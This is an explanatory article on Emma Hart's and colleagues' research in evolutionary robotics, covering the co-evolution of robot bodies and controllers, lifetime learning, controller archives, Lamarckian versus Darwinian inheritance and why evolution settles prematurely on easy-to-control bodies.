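# Emma Hart's research on evolving robot bodies and controllers with lifetime learning

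## Why a newly evolved robot has to learn

Emma Hart is a computer scientist at Edinburgh Napier University who works on evolutionary computation, which solves problems by imitating biological evolution. She was an investigator on Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE), a project of three British universities and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam that ran from August 2018 to December 2022 and aimed to breed robots for unknown or extreme environments. The roboticist Alan Winfield, also an investigator, described the plan in Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018). The team would print each new robot, train it in a nursery, test it in a mock nuclear plant, and combine the genomes of the fittest to make the next generation. He added that "we have no idea what the robots we breed will look like".

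A simulated population was to evolve alongside the physical one and interbreed with it because, according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Autonomous Robot Evolution* page, each method has problems on its own. Evolution in hardware is slow and expensive, while simulators contain hidden errors, so designs that do well on a computer often fail once built, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. In The Conversation's *We're teaching robots to evolve autonomously*, Hart named nuclear waste clean-up as the first planned use. She described robots that evolve far from human supervision, perhaps on other planets, as the long-term hope.

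Artificial evolution starts from a population of genomes. In robotics, a genome is an encoded description from which a machine or a simulator can build one robot. Each robot attempts a task, such as driving to a beacon, and its score is its fitness. Robots with higher fitness are more likely to become parents. The program makes new genomes by mixing parts of two parents' genomes (recombination) and altering some values at random (mutation), builds the robots that the new genomes describe, and repeats the process. Nobody has to know beforehand what a good design looks like, as long as candidates can be built and scored. German engineers used artificial evolution in the 1960s to shape a hinged plate and later a gas nozzle, as Hart and her Napier colleague Léni Le Goff recount in their survey *Artificial evolution of robot bodies and control* (2021).

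While a nozzle's score depends on its shape, a robot's depends on both its body plan (the skeleton and the parts attached to it) and its controller, the neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for wheels and joints. Most early work kept a hand-designed body and evolved only the controller. Hart and Le Goff argue for evolving the two together, because a well-designed body does work that the controller would otherwise have to do. For example, the muscles and tendons of a human leg are elastic and adjust to the impact of the ground without any nerve signal. An engineer who fixes the body first also decides, perhaps badly, how much the controller must handle.

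### The mismatch between body and controller

A biological population is a single species, so offspring resemble their parents. But when robots' bodies and controllers evolve together, with no starting assumptions about the right design, the population may contain wheeled, swimming and flying robots that all interbreed. A child can then look like neither parent, and a controller that worked well in a parent may not even connect to the child's parts.

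In ARE's simulated robots, the number of controller inputs and outputs depends on how many sensors, wheels and joints the robot has. Le Goff, Buchanan and colleagues specify in *Morpho-evolution with learning using a controller archive as an inheritance mechanism* (2021) that each sensor feeds the controller two inputs: whether it detects a beacon, and how far away the nearest obstacle is. The controller has one output for each wheel, which sets the wheel's speed, and one for each joint, which sets how fast the joint swings back and forth. Two parents could have a child with the first parent's number of wheels and the second parent's numbers of sensors and joints.

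| Robot | Sensors | Wheels | Joints | Inputs needed | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Second parent | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Child | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first parent's controller has four inputs, and the child's single sensor can fill only two of them. The second parent's controller has the right number of inputs but produces four commands for a body with three moving parts.

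Splicing the two controllers together does not help either. In these robots, a layer of eight neurons connects to every input and every output, so the first parent has 8 × (4 + 2) = 48 connections to its sensors and motors, and the second has 8 × (2 + 4) = 48. The two lists of connection weights are the same length, but some positions that hold sensor weights in one list hold motor weights in the other. Both lists are also too long for the child, which needs only 40 connections.

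Giving two robots the same number of sensors and wheels removes only the most basic mismatch between them. Two robots with one sensor and two wheels can still have skeletons of quite different sizes, with the parts in different places, so controller weights that steer one well may drive the other into a wall.

This also affects how bodies evolve, because fitness measures the body and controller together. A promising new body with a poorly matched controller scores badly and drops out of the population before anyone can tell how well it could have performed.

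### An infancy for robots

The proposal to give each robot time to practise is older than ARE. *The Triangle of Life* (Eiben, Bredeche and colleagues, 2013) described a robot's life as a triangle. The corners are moments: conception, when construction from a new genome begins; delivery, when the body is complete; and fertility, when the robot may reproduce. The sides are construction, an infancy spent learning, and mature life, which leads to the conception of the next robot. Four of the paper's seven researchers (Gusti Eiben, Jon Timmis, Andy Tyrrell and Winfield) later ran ARE with Hart.

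They argued that a robot needs an infancy because recombination and mutation can break up a good pairing of body and controller, so a newborn robot, like a newborn calf, has to learn to use its own body. Producing offspring also takes a lot of resources, so a robot should pass a test before it has any. The experimenter chooses the test, which might be based on speed, energy collected, number of collisions, or age.

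*Real-World Robot Evolution* notes that learning had been optional in artificial evolution generally. In *If it evolves it needs to learn*, Eiben and Hart (2020) argued that once bodies can evolve, "the evolutionary process must be augmented with lifetime learning".

Eiben and Hart describe two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution produces new robots. In the inner loop, a learning algorithm starts from the controller a robot inherited and tries out variations in its finished body. Learning stops when the robot reaches a required standard or the algorithm has used its allotted number of evaluations, each of which is one trial of one controller in one body. Robots that miss the standard are recycled. The others enter the arena where they live and work, and their fitness there depends on the controller they have learned. Eiben and Hart use task performance to compare controllers in the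 same body and fitness to compare different robots.

Lifetime learning is much easier to justify in hardware than in simulation. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2022), a study from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, assumes that a robot takes 12 hours to manufacture, a new controller takes 10 seconds to compute and install, and a trial lasts a minute. Making and testing 1,000 robots would then take about 501 days, while testing 1,000 controllers in an existing robot would take less than one. Hart and Le Goff put the production time in ARE at up to six hours per robot, which halves the first figure but doesn't change the conclusion. When a body takes that long to make, it would be foolish to judge it on a one-minute trial with a controller made for a different body.

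A simulated body, on the other hand, takes almost no resources to build. Most of the computing time goes to evaluations, and a learning phase of N evaluations per robot multiplies their number by N. The Amsterdam study reports that a few hundred or a few thousand are common. Without learning, the same computing time would be enough to test hundreds of times as many bodies. The mismatch argument does not show which use of that time is better, so it does not justify saying that a simulated robot "must" learn. Evolution without any learning has also produced robots that perform well.

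### Four ways to combine evolution and learning

Hart and Le Goff sort the field into four schemes. Those robots belong to the first, evolution alone, in which a child inherits its body and controller and does not learn during its lifetime. Most of the examples avoid the mismatch by restricting the bodies. Stensby and colleagues evolved two-legged walkers in which only the limb dimensions could change, so the same network fitted every robot. Other groups built robots from modules that each carry their own simple, wave-like motor signal. Any arrangement of modules then comes with a working controller, but the designs the review discusses have no sensors to coordinate.

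Cheney and colleagues, who evolved soft robots made of small cubes, found that the population converged prematurely on one kind of body, because newly altered bodies came with poor controllers and were outcompeted. They reduced the selection pressure on these new robots for a time so that further mutations could improve the controllers. This resembles an infancy, but *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* points out that it protects the new robot from better-adapted rivals and lets it reproduce in the meantime, whereas the Triangle of Life protects the rest of the population from the new robot's possibly inferior genes by not letting it reproduce until it has learned.

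The second scheme adds individual learning. Each new robot improves the controller it inherited, or learns one from scratch, and its performance after learning determines its fitness. Learning does not change the genome, so the next generation does not inherit what the robot learned. It can still influence evolution, because robots whose bodies make learning more successful have higher fitness and leave more offspring. This selection for robots that learn well is called the Baldwin effect.

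Hart and Le Goff cite two simulation studies as evidence that evolution can produce bodies that make learning easier. Gupta and colleagues trained every robot from scratch and found that later generations reached a set level of fitness sooner. Miras and colleagues let robots start from inherited controllers and found that the improvement from learning, measured from birth, grew over the generations. The first study is stronger evidence because every controller started from nothing, so the faster learning has to come from the bodies. In the second, the growing improvement may partly reflect evolved controllers that gave the learning algorithm better starting points.

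The third scheme writes the learned controller back into the genome. This is Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Both Lamarckian and Darwinian systems select robots by their performance after learning, but a Darwinian system, in Eiben and Hart's usage, passes on the controller the parent was born with instead of the one it learned.

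Lamarckian inheritance, in which a robot passes what it has learned to its offspring, faces two obstacles. The first is that a parent's learned weights are useless to a child with different parts. The second, described in a footnote to the 2020 paper, arises when the genome holds instructions for generating a controller and learning adjusts the generated controller directly. Lamarckian inheritance is then impossible, because the improved weights do not translate back into instructions. Eiben and Hart called it an open question whether a Lamarckian system was advisable, though they found the first results encouraging. Later results also lean in its favour. *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) reports that Lamarckian inheritance has still had limited attention in the field, but that studies have shown advantages over Darwinian inheritance.

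In the fourth scheme, which Hart and Le Goff call cultural learning, robots begin learning from a shared store of controllers that earlier generations built up. ARE's version, the controller archive, holds the best controller found so far for each combination of sensors, wheels and joints. The child in the table would start with the best controller from any earlier robot with one sensor, two wheels and one joint, whether or not that robot was an ancestor. If there had been no such robot, the child would start from scratch.

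### Generating a controller for any body

The main alternative to inheriting a set of weights is inheriting a way to generate them. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network that takes the positions of two parts and returns the weight of the connection between them. The CPPN evolves, and the program queries it once for each connection the new body needs. The child above would need 40 queries for its links to sensors and motors. Every body therefore gets a controller with the right inputs and outputs.

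Hart and Le Goff credit the method with deriving the weights from where the parts sit on the body, producing regular patterns of connections that suit walking and swimming, and being able to describe a very large network with a very short genome. Its main drawback is that a small change to the genome can transform the controller while a large change can leave it much the same, so good genomes are a poor guide to finding better ones. Several groups have also found that evolution progresses more slowly with such indirect encodings than with direct ones, which is a serious problem if each trial uses a physical robot. When Veenstra and colleagues compared encodings for modular robots using a fixed number of evaluations, a direct encoding and one based on growth rules produced the best performers, while a CPPN kept the population most diverse.

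A controller with the right structure may still behave badly. Hart and Le Goff expect that even generated controllers will need tuning to their bodies, so the CPPN is more an alternative to inheriting weights than to learning. For ARE, Le Goff and colleagues use a CPPN to generate only the body, and the robot learns its controller's weights directly.

If evolution can change the number of sensors or motors but the controller has fixed inputs and outputs, some children will not fit their parents' controllers, as the table shows. That much is clear without an experiment, but experiments are needed to find out how often the mismatch makes a good body perform badly, and how many evaluations a learning phase is worth. Hart and Le Goff's survey cannot answer these questions, because the systems it covers differ in their bodies, tasks and learning algorithms as well as in their schemes, and a better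 result might come from any of these. As late as May 2022, *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* described an empirical assessment of the Triangle of Life's learning phase as still lacking, although it acknowledged that Miras and colleagues had already combined evolution and learning successfully. A direct test has to run the same kind of robot on the same task with and without the learning phase, and count every evaluation that each version uses.

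## Simulation experiments on learning and inheritance

ARE researchers ran two simulation experiments that come close to such a test. Le Goff and colleagues evolved robots with and without the controller archive, and a later study compared evolution alone with two forms of learning. Both experiments used ARE's type of robot, which has a free-form skeleton fitted with wheels, joints and sensors.

### One generation with the controller archive

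A generation in the archive experiment has 25 robots, and the program takes each of them through the same steps.

1. A CPPN generates the body. The program divides a cube of space, up to 23 cm across, into small cells and gives the CPPN each cell's coordinates and its distance from the centre. One output determines whether the cell contains skeleton. On the skeleton's surface, the highest of four other outputs determines whether a wheel, joint, sensor or caster goes there. The program then removes parts that collide or that ARE's machines could not assemble.
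2. The program looks up the robot's type in the archive. Learning starts from the stored controller or, if there is none, from random weights.
3. NIPES, the learning algorithm, tries to improve the controller for up to 200 evaluations. It stops sooner if the robot reaches a target score, or if the robot has barely moved after 50 evaluations.
4. The robot's best score becomes its fitness. Its controller enters the archive if the slot for its type is empty or if it outscores the controller already there.
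5. The program breeds the next generation from the CPPNs of the fitter robots.

A stored controller can remain in use long after the robot that learned it has dropped out of the population.

### The tasks and the learning algorithm

In the light-seeking task, a robot has to find a beacon in a square arena with sides of two metres. Its score is

F = 1 − d / 2.83 m

where d is the distance from the robot's final position to the beacon and 2.83 m is the arena's diagonal. A robot that stops 50 cm away scores 1 − 0.5/2.83 = 0.82. Learning ends at a score of 0.95, which corresponds to a distance of 14 cm. Each controller faces three beacon positions and receives the average score, so a robot could pass by driving exactly onto two beacons and stopping 40 cm short of the third.

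In the exploration task, the robot moves among obstacles on a floor divided into a grid of 64 zones, each 25 cm square. Its score is the share of zones it visits in 30 seconds.

A score based on distance to the beacon can mislead a learning algorithm, because a controller that drives straight at a wall in front of the beacon may score better than one that starts on the long way round. NIPES therefore rewards new behaviour first. It is a variant of CMA-ES, a standard optimisation method that treats a controller's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. CMA-ES draws a batch of controllers from a bell-shaped distribution around a central point, tests them, and then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. If the archive has a suitable controller, the first distribution is centred on it.

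NIPES ranks the controllers in a batch by

η × novelty + (1 − η) × task score

Novelty is the average distance from the robot's end point to the 15 nearest end points in the current batch and a record of earlier ones. The weight η starts at 1, so only novelty counts at first, and it falls by 0.05 with each batch. After ten batches novelty and task score have equal weight, and after twenty only the task score counts. NIPES restarts if the best score stalls over twenty batches or if all the robots in a batch end up in nearly the same place. Each restart returns η to 1 and doubles the batch size, which widens the search.

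The first batches contain ten controllers each, so twenty batches use 200 evaluations. Le Goff and colleagues therefore call 200 evaluations the minimum for NIPES to work at its full potential. For the same reason, few robots in the archive experiment can have got far beyond the first cycle.

Le Goff, Buchanan and colleagues, who designed NIPES, had already tested it on a hand-designed robot with two wheels. *Sample and time efficient policy learning with CMA-ES and Bayesian Optimisation* reports that NIPES needed fewer than 1,000 evaluations on average to reach a target, and only about 100 in one maze. They also tried Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of which controllers are likely to work, but it took about 17 hours of computing for 300 evaluations. An allowance of 200 evaluations is thus enough for some problems but too small for others, where a good starting controller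 should help most.

### What the archive added

Le Goff and colleagues ran each version 20 times, for 20 generations on exploration and 15 on light-seeking.

| Result | With archive | Without archive |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration: zones visited by the best robots, out of 64 | 26 to 28 | 22 to 24 |
| Open arena: generations needed to reach the beacon | about 4 | about 6 |
| Open arena: runs that succeeded | all 20 | some failed |
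| Escape room: final fitness | similar | similar |

In the escape room, a walled arena, the archive did not improve final fitness, although robots there also started with better scores. On the light-seeking task in general, robots with the archive needed fewer evaluations per generation because more of them reached the target score early.

These gains suggest that controllers transfer between quite different bodies. Robots of the same type can have very different skeletons, yet a stored controller was on average a better starting point than random weights.

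To test whether NIPES improved the results, the team replaced it with 100 randomly chosen controllers per body. The best robots then visited only 8 or 9 zones. Both versions used 100,000 evaluations in total, so extra trials do not explain the advantage of learning. However, random search is a weak baseline. The test shows that a directed search for a controller beats an undirected one, but not how well evolution would do if children inherited controllers and did no learning during their lifetimes.

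The team also varied how it divided the evaluations between bodies and learning. Runs ranged from 1,000 bodies with 100 evaluations each to 125 bodies with 800 each. Those with 800 evaluations per body did worst. The others ended at similar levels, and the runs with 100 were quickest, reaching 25 zones after about 15,000 evaluations. On this task, a short learning phase was worthwhile, but a very long one left too few evaluations for the search for bodies.

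The paper is inconsistent about how the archive helps. In the abstract, Le Goff and colleagues write that "both the speed and magnitude of learning" increase over time compared with learning from scratch. In the results, they report that initial scores rose over the generations, but the gain from learning (the difference between a robot's initial and best scores) stayed constant with and without the archive. A supplementary plot also shows that robots with better initial scores gained less, as expected, since they had less room to improve. The results support a more modest claim than the abstract makes, which is that the archive let later robots start from higher scores but they did not become better at learning.

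### Evolution alone against two kinds of learning

*Evaluation of frameworks that combine evolution and learning to design robots*, by Li, Buchanan and colleagues, included a version that the archive experiment lacked, in which robots inherited a controller but did not learn. Each genome contains two CPPNs, one for the body and one for the controller. Learning changes the controller's CPPN instead of the weights it generates, so the program can write the improved CPPN back into the genome. This avoids both obstacles to Lamarckian inheritance.

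For each robot that learns, the program creates 25 controller CPPNs, including the inherited one, and evolves them for ten generations in the same body, for a total of 250 evaluations. Li and colleagues compared evolution alone, learning without inheritance (the Darwinian scheme) and learning with inheritance (the Lamarckian scheme).

The robots had to reach a beacon 1.06 m away in 30 seconds. In the escape room, walls surround the starting point, and only one of the gaps at the corners gives a view of the beacon. The amphitheatre has steps to climb. The escape amphitheatre combines steps with walls and has narrower gaps. The score in this study is 1 − d/1.06 m, where d is the robot's distance from the beacon, and negative values count as zero. A robot that never moves therefore scores zero. The archive experiment's formula would have given it 0.63, so the fitness values in the two studies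 are not comparable.

Each run had 50 robots and ten generations, and the team repeated it 20 times. Learning with inheritance did best in all three arenas. Its lead was small and roughly constant in the escape room, but grew with each generation in the escape amphitheatre. Li and colleagues report that learning with inheritance approximately doubled the best fitness compared with evolution alone. Learning without inheritance did no better than evolution alone.

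The doubling is hard to interpret because the paper gives no separate budget for evolution alone. It lists 125,500 evaluations in total, with 125,000 for learning (50 × 10 × 250) and 500 for evolution (50 × 10). If evolution alone used the same population and number of generations, it had only 500 evaluations and would have needed 2,510 generations instead of ten to match the learning schemes. Some or all of the improvement could then come from extra computing. The comparison therefore cannot establish, for simulated robots, Li and colleagues' claim that learning is "essential" for evolving robots of this complexity.

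*The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* also reports that modular robots performed much better with learning than with evolution alone, and reached a given fitness in fewer generations. However, it measures efficiency by the number of new robots produced, not the number of evaluations, which take up the most computing time in simulation.

The comparison between the two learning schemes is much more reliable because both had the same budget. It shows that passing on what a robot had learned improved later generations.

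The poor result for learning without inheritance is odd. A robot that tries 250 controllers, including the one it inherited, and keeps the best score should almost never do worse than it would have done without learning, and should usually do better. One possible explanation is that evolution alone had more evaluations than the settings indicate. Another is that the published pseudocode evaluates every robot again after learning. If that evaluation used the controller in the genome, the score would not have reflected what the robots without inheritance had learned. Li and colleagues state that fitness after learning guided selection in both schemes, so this second explanation remains a guess, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment.

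### The missing Baldwin effect

If learning without inheritance brought no benefit, selection for robots that learn well (the Baldwin effect) was absent or too weak to matter. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues at Stanford University found the opposite in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021). They evolved simulated animals with jointed limbs on flat ground, rough ground, and rough ground with a box to push. Each run trained about 4,000 bodies. Every newborn learned from scratch for five million steps, where a step is a single exchange with its surroundings.

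Within ten generations, the average time needed to reach a fixed level of fitness had halved. In one lineage, the eighth generation matched the first generation's final performance in a fifth of the time. Selection depended only on performance at the end of learning, not on learning speed. Gupta and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured stable bodies that used little energy, and that such bodies are better at the task and easier to learn to control.

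Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the design space, and propose that inheriting learned controllers speeds up evolution when that space is very complex. The Stanford robots consist of rigid parts joined by motorised hinges, whereas ARE's have free-form skeletons and can combine wheels, joints and sensors.

This is plausible, but the Stanford space still contains about 10^18 different bodies with fewer than ten limbs. Its robots are always symmetrical, which makes left-right balance easier to learn, and the two studies differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues tested at most 500 bodies per run and gave each one 250 short trials. They also looked for the effect in final fitness, while Gupta and colleagues measured how quickly robots learned. Bodies in the ARE study might have become somewhat easier to control without this showing up in the scores.

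### Inheritance in changing environments

Other groups have since compared the two kinds of inheritance with equal learning budgets. In *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) evolved modular robots that had to visit two target points in order. Each robot had 280 learning evaluations. After 30 generations, average fitness was about 25% higher with Lamarckian than with Darwinian inheritance, and the Lamarckian populations had reached the Darwinian populations' final level by about generation 14.

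In that study, the gain from learning grew even when the researchers gave every newborn a random body, although less steeply. Some of the growth must therefore come from controllers that cope with many different bodies, rather than from better bodies.

Luo and colleagues had used an unchanging environment and warned that inherited learning might be harmful if conditions changed. Several earlier studies outside robotics had found that Lamarckian inheritance loses its advantage in rapidly changing environments. But *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2024) found that Lamarckian inheritance still outperformed Darwinian inheritance in modular robots.

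de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They evolved two-dimensional soft robots made of up to 25 blocks, some of which expand and contract like muscles. Every block runs a copy of the same small network, so any controller fits any body. Each run had 100 robots, 100 generations and 50 learning trials per robot, and the team ran every setting 20 times with two learning methods, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning.

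On rough ground that changed between generations, Lamarckian inheritance worked better than Darwinian inheritance however much the ground changed, because a way of walking that works on one set of bumps mostly works on another. The team then put the robots on flat ground and reversed the required direction of travel every generation. This time Darwinian inheritance worked better with both learning methods, because each Lamarckian child inherited a controller trained to go the wrong way. The worst combination was Lamarckian inheritance with reinforcement learning, which tends to refine what it starts with.

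Adding one sensor input that indicated the required direction made Lamarckian inheritance better than Darwinian again, and moved its combination with reinforcement learning from worst to best. Over several generations the robots had learned to use the signal, so the controllers they passed on worked in both directions. The sensor made no difference under Darwinian inheritance. De Bruin and colleagues conclude that Lamarckian inheritance does worse only when new conditions require conflicting behaviour and the robot cannot detect the change.

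Reversing the task every generation is an especially harsh test because a parent's experience is always wrong for its offspring. An archive like ARE's might still have trouble when the task changes less often. It replaces a controller only when another scores higher, so a controller that scored well under old conditions could stay in the archive long after it is outdated.

### Learning from robots other than the parent

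The archive lets a robot start from a controller that an unrelated robot learned. In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots*, de Bruin, Glette and colleagues (2026) tested which robots make the best teachers. Their soft robots had to walk on flat ground, climb steps, carry a box, or catch a falling box and carry it. They did 20 runs for each combination of task and method, and each run had 200 robots, 50 generations and 50 learning trials per robot.

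In the social versions, a newborn robot began by testing eight controllers from the previous generation. These came from its parent, the best robots, the robots with the most similar bodies, or robots picked at random. Except when they came from the parent, the eight could all come from one teacher or from eight different ones. In the version without social learning, the newborn inherited only the unlearned controller in its parent's genome.

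Six of the seven social methods beat individual learning on at least three of the four tasks. The exception was learning from a single random robot. Eight teachers were generally better than one, though the difference was rarely statistically significant. Learning from robots with similar bodies worked no better than learning from the most successful robots, whatever their shape. ARE would still have to sort controllers by type to make them fit, but among those that fit, quality may matter more than how similar the two bodies are.

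The team then took the best evolved bodies for the three tasks that did not vary between trials and trained controllers for them from scratch, with 500 trials instead of 50. The differences between the methods disappeared. Social learning had found better controllers within a short learning phase, but the bodies it produced had no more potential than the others.

This suggests another reason why the Stanford robots did well without inheriting controllers and ARE's did not. Inheriting a controller helps most when there is little time to learn, and the Stanford robots had far more practice. Li and colleagues doubled the size and the length of the learning phase and found little benefit, but they tried this only in the scheme with inheritance, so their results don't show whether robots that inherited nothing from their parents' learning would have caught up with more time.

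## Which bodies evolution settles on

Robots with very different bodies can earn the same score, so researchers cannot tell from performance alone which bodies evolution has produced. They have to repeat an experiment many times and count the bodies that score highest. Le Goff and Hart (2021) did this for ARE's simulated robots in *On the challenges of jointly optimising robot morphology and control*.

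### Forty winners, thirteen types

Hart and her colleagues compared two ways of finding a controller for each new body. The strong learner was NIPES with the controller archive, which had up to 200 evaluations per body. The weak learner tried 100 random controllers and kept the best. Each population had 20 bodies. Evolution ran for 20 generations with NIPES and 40 with random sampling, so either could use up to 80,000 evaluations, though NIPES usually used fewer. The robots had to reach a beacon in one of two environments, Hard Race and Two Rooms, and the researchers ran each combination of learner and environment ten times.

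NIPES scored higher in both environments, and random sampling never reached the success threshold of 0.95. But NIPES explored fewer robot types, meaning combinations of sensors, wheels and joints.

| Average number of types explored per run | Hard Race | Two Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| NIPES, 20 generations | 50 | 50 |
| Random sampling, 20 generations | 69 | 63 |
| Random sampling, 40 generations | 83 | 73 |

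After 20 generations both learners had tried 400 bodies, so the gap does not come from the number of bodies tested.

The best robots from each of the 40 runs belonged to only 13 types. Hart and Le Goff's survey compares this figure with the 1,024 possible types. That makes the result look more regular than it is, because 40 winners cannot fill more than 40 types, and a typical run explored well under a hundred. A fairer comparison is with chance. If the winners had been spread at random over just 50 types, about 28 types should have appeared, which is still far more than 13.

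The learner also affected which body types won. In Hard Race, half of the NIPES runs ended on the same type, a two-wheeled robot, and none of the random-sampling runs did. Otherwise, the two learners often led to the same winning types within an environment.

Bodies also settled early. In Hard Race with NIPES, the best robots converged on three wheels within a couple of generations and had lost their joints after about seven. The paper does not explain how the three wheels fit with the two-wheeled type that won half the runs. Scores levelled off at about the same time as the bodies settled, which suggests that further learning could do little to improve the performance of those that remained.

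### Light-seeking robots without sensors

In Two Rooms, the best NIPES robots had lost their sensors by about generation 10, which is strange because the task is to find a beacon. Le Goff and Hart took the low number of sensors as a sign that evolution had settled on inferior bodies.

In the archive study, by contrast, the best light-seeking robots kept at least one sensor. Each controller had to cope with three beacon positions, whereas the beacon in Two Rooms stayed in one place. A robot without sensors can score well against a fixed beacon if its controller happens to produce the right route, but it can't reach three different positions by repeating that route. Li and colleagues make a similar point about their escape room, where every robot started from the same spot facing the same way and might have reached the target by "pure luck".

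This explanation is an inference across separate experiments in different arenas. It accounts for why sensors were unnecessary in Two Rooms, but not why they disappeared, since random sampling kept some robots with a sensor there and tended to drop joints instead. One reason to lose a sensor is that learning is easier without it. In the archive study's controllers, each sensor adds 16 connections whose weights the robot has to learn.

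The experimenters wanted robots that seek light, but they rewarded robots for ending up near a particular point. By that score, a blind robot that reaches the beacon does not have an inferior body. Something similar happened on the archive study's exploration task, where most of the best robots had no sensors even though the arena contained obstacles. Le Goff and colleagues observe that a blind robot can easily visit many zones.

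### Wheels, joints and the floor

Most of the successful robots in the archive study had three to five wheels and no joints, on both tasks and in all three arenas. The floors were flat, so joints gave little advantage. The most efficient explorer and the most efficient light-seeker looked much alike, and both had few parts, although the score did not reward having few parts.

In Li and colleagues' stepped amphitheatres, robots that inherited learned controllers used more joints, sensors and casters than robots evolved without that inheritance. Joints can tilt a wheeled body over a step or serve as legs. The populations were about equally diverse under all three schemes, so inheritance changed which bodies evolved but did not widen their range. The comparison covers only robots that scored above 0.3, and it counts parts without considering their positions.

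According to Hart and Le Goff's survey, Miras and colleagues found that modular robots evolved with learning were significantly larger than those evolved without it but had a similar number of limbs.

### Why easy bodies win

In the archive study, Le Goff and colleagues said that ARE converged prematurely because promising bodies that take a long time to learn lose to ones that are easy to control. Cheney and colleagues had given the same explanation for soft robots in 2016. Le Goff's team added that their algorithm replaced the whole population at once, which lets the descendants of one successful robot take over quickly.

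Testing this explanation requires knowing how good each discarded body could have become. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) estimated this for all 1,305,840 workable soft robot bodies that fit in a three-by-three grid. They evolved a controller for each body separately and took the best score as the body's potential. They then ran three established algorithms 100 times each, evolving bodies and controllers together with no learning during a robot's life.

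A result counted as near-optimal if it lay in the top 30% of the range of scores, which 308 bodies could reach. The three algorithms, run 100 times each, found such a body in only 17, 22 and 13 runs. Depending on the algorithm, between 38 and 78 runs ended on a body with less potential than one that differed by a single block.

The algorithms missed these better neighbours because a newly changed body usually scored well below its potential with the controller it inherited. When Mertan and Cheney selected bodies by their estimated potential instead, evolution consistently found near-optimal ones with less computing. That comparison leaves out the huge effort of measuring the potentials beforehand. The result is strong evidence for the mismatch explanation in this small design space.

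A learning phase should narrow the gap between a body's score and its potential, but a short one may not be enough, because the ranking of the best bodies early in training was unrelated to their final ranking. For two of the five best bodies, a controller trained in the fixed body was unlikely to match the one that had evolved while the body was changing.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, tested how the length of the learning phase affects the bodies that evolve. Their soft robots fitted a five-by-five grid and had to carry a box, push a box or cross a deformable bridge. Each robot learned from scratch for between 200 and 3,000 iterations, where an iteration is a round of practice followed by an update to the controller. They described each body's learning curve with two numbers:

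score after C iterations ≈ A × tanh(α × C / 3,000)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so A is the highest score the body can approach and α sets how fast it gets there. For example, a hypothetical fast learner might have A = 6 and α = 4, and a slow learner A = 10 and α = 1.5. The fast learner would lead by 3.5 to 2.4 after 500 iterations but trail by 6.0 to 9.1 after 3,000.

Among 250 of the best box-carrying robots, A and α were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Stopping learning early therefore favoured fast learners without favouring bodies with a high ceiling. Longer learning generally produced a more diverse set of high-performing bodies.

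This seems to contradict Le Goff and Hart's finding that their weaker learner explored more types. But they counted every type that a run produced, including failures, while Song and colleagues measured diversity only among the top 5% of bodies. The archive may also have narrowed Le Goff and Hart's search, because it gave familiar types a good starting controller while new types started from random weights. They did not run NIPES without the archive, so they could not separate the archive's effect from the learner's.

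Song and colleagues also argue that the Baldwin effect appeared in the Stanford robots because training stopped while the robots were still improving. They did not repeat the Stanford experiment, so their explanation remains a hypothesis for robots with rigid parts.

### Attempts to keep more bodies in the running

In the archive study, Le Goff and colleagues suggested protecting new bodies from competition, giving them larger learning budgets, and choosing parents from small groups so that a weak new robot does not always compete with the strongest ones. Researchers have since tested versions of all three.

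Protecting new bodies from selection has had mixed results. Mertan and Cheney compared three algorithms, including Cheney's method, which reduces the selection pressure on new bodies. It had the fewest near-optimal runs, 13 out of 100, but produced the best single robot. Their version protected a robot after any change to its body, whereas the original required a change above a set size. *Fertility During Learning in Evolutionary Robot Systems* reports that letting robots reproduce while they are still learning produced fitter robots and more diverse populations than either Cheney's method or the Triangle of Life, in which infants cannot reproduce.

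In *An Investigation of the Factors Influencing Evolutionary Dynamics in the Joint Evolution*, Le Goff, Buchanan and Hart (2024) tested five versions of the algorithm on an exploration task, with 15 runs each. They chose parents from random groups of four. Removing the oldest robots to make room for new ones preserved diversity for longer but led to the lowest scores. Removing the worst robot each time a new one finished learning led to the best scores but the least varied winners. Rewarding unusual bodies kept diversity high for the longest time, although diversity ended at a level similar to that in the other versions. No version reliably produced both high scores and diverse bodies.

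Song and colleagues' remedy, AdaControl, adjusts the learning budget for the whole population. Every robot first learns for 500 iterations, and the program provisionally picks the survivors. If the survivors' average α is more than 10% above the population's, selection is favouring fast learners, so every robot learns for another 100 iterations before the program checks again, up to a limit of 2,000. AdaControl matched the results of 3,000 iterations with 65% to 81% fewer iterations. On the two box tasks, it also found a more diverse set of good bodies.

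Song and colleagues compared AdaControl with an adaptation of a 2024 method by Le Goff and Hart, which sets each robot's learning time according to a target for improvement. The adaptation used more iterations than AdaControl and found no high-performing bodies on the bridge task. But they had moved the method from a system that adds robots one at a time to one that updates the whole population together, so the original might have done better.

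Le Goff and Smith (2024), in *Efficient and Diverse Generative Robot Designs using Evolution and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the long learning phase with a controller that adapts within seconds, so the program can test many more bodies. The controller continually adjusts itself so that the robot's actions have large but predictable effects on its sensor readings. Aiming only for large effects would make the robot move chaotically, and aiming only for predictability would keep it still.

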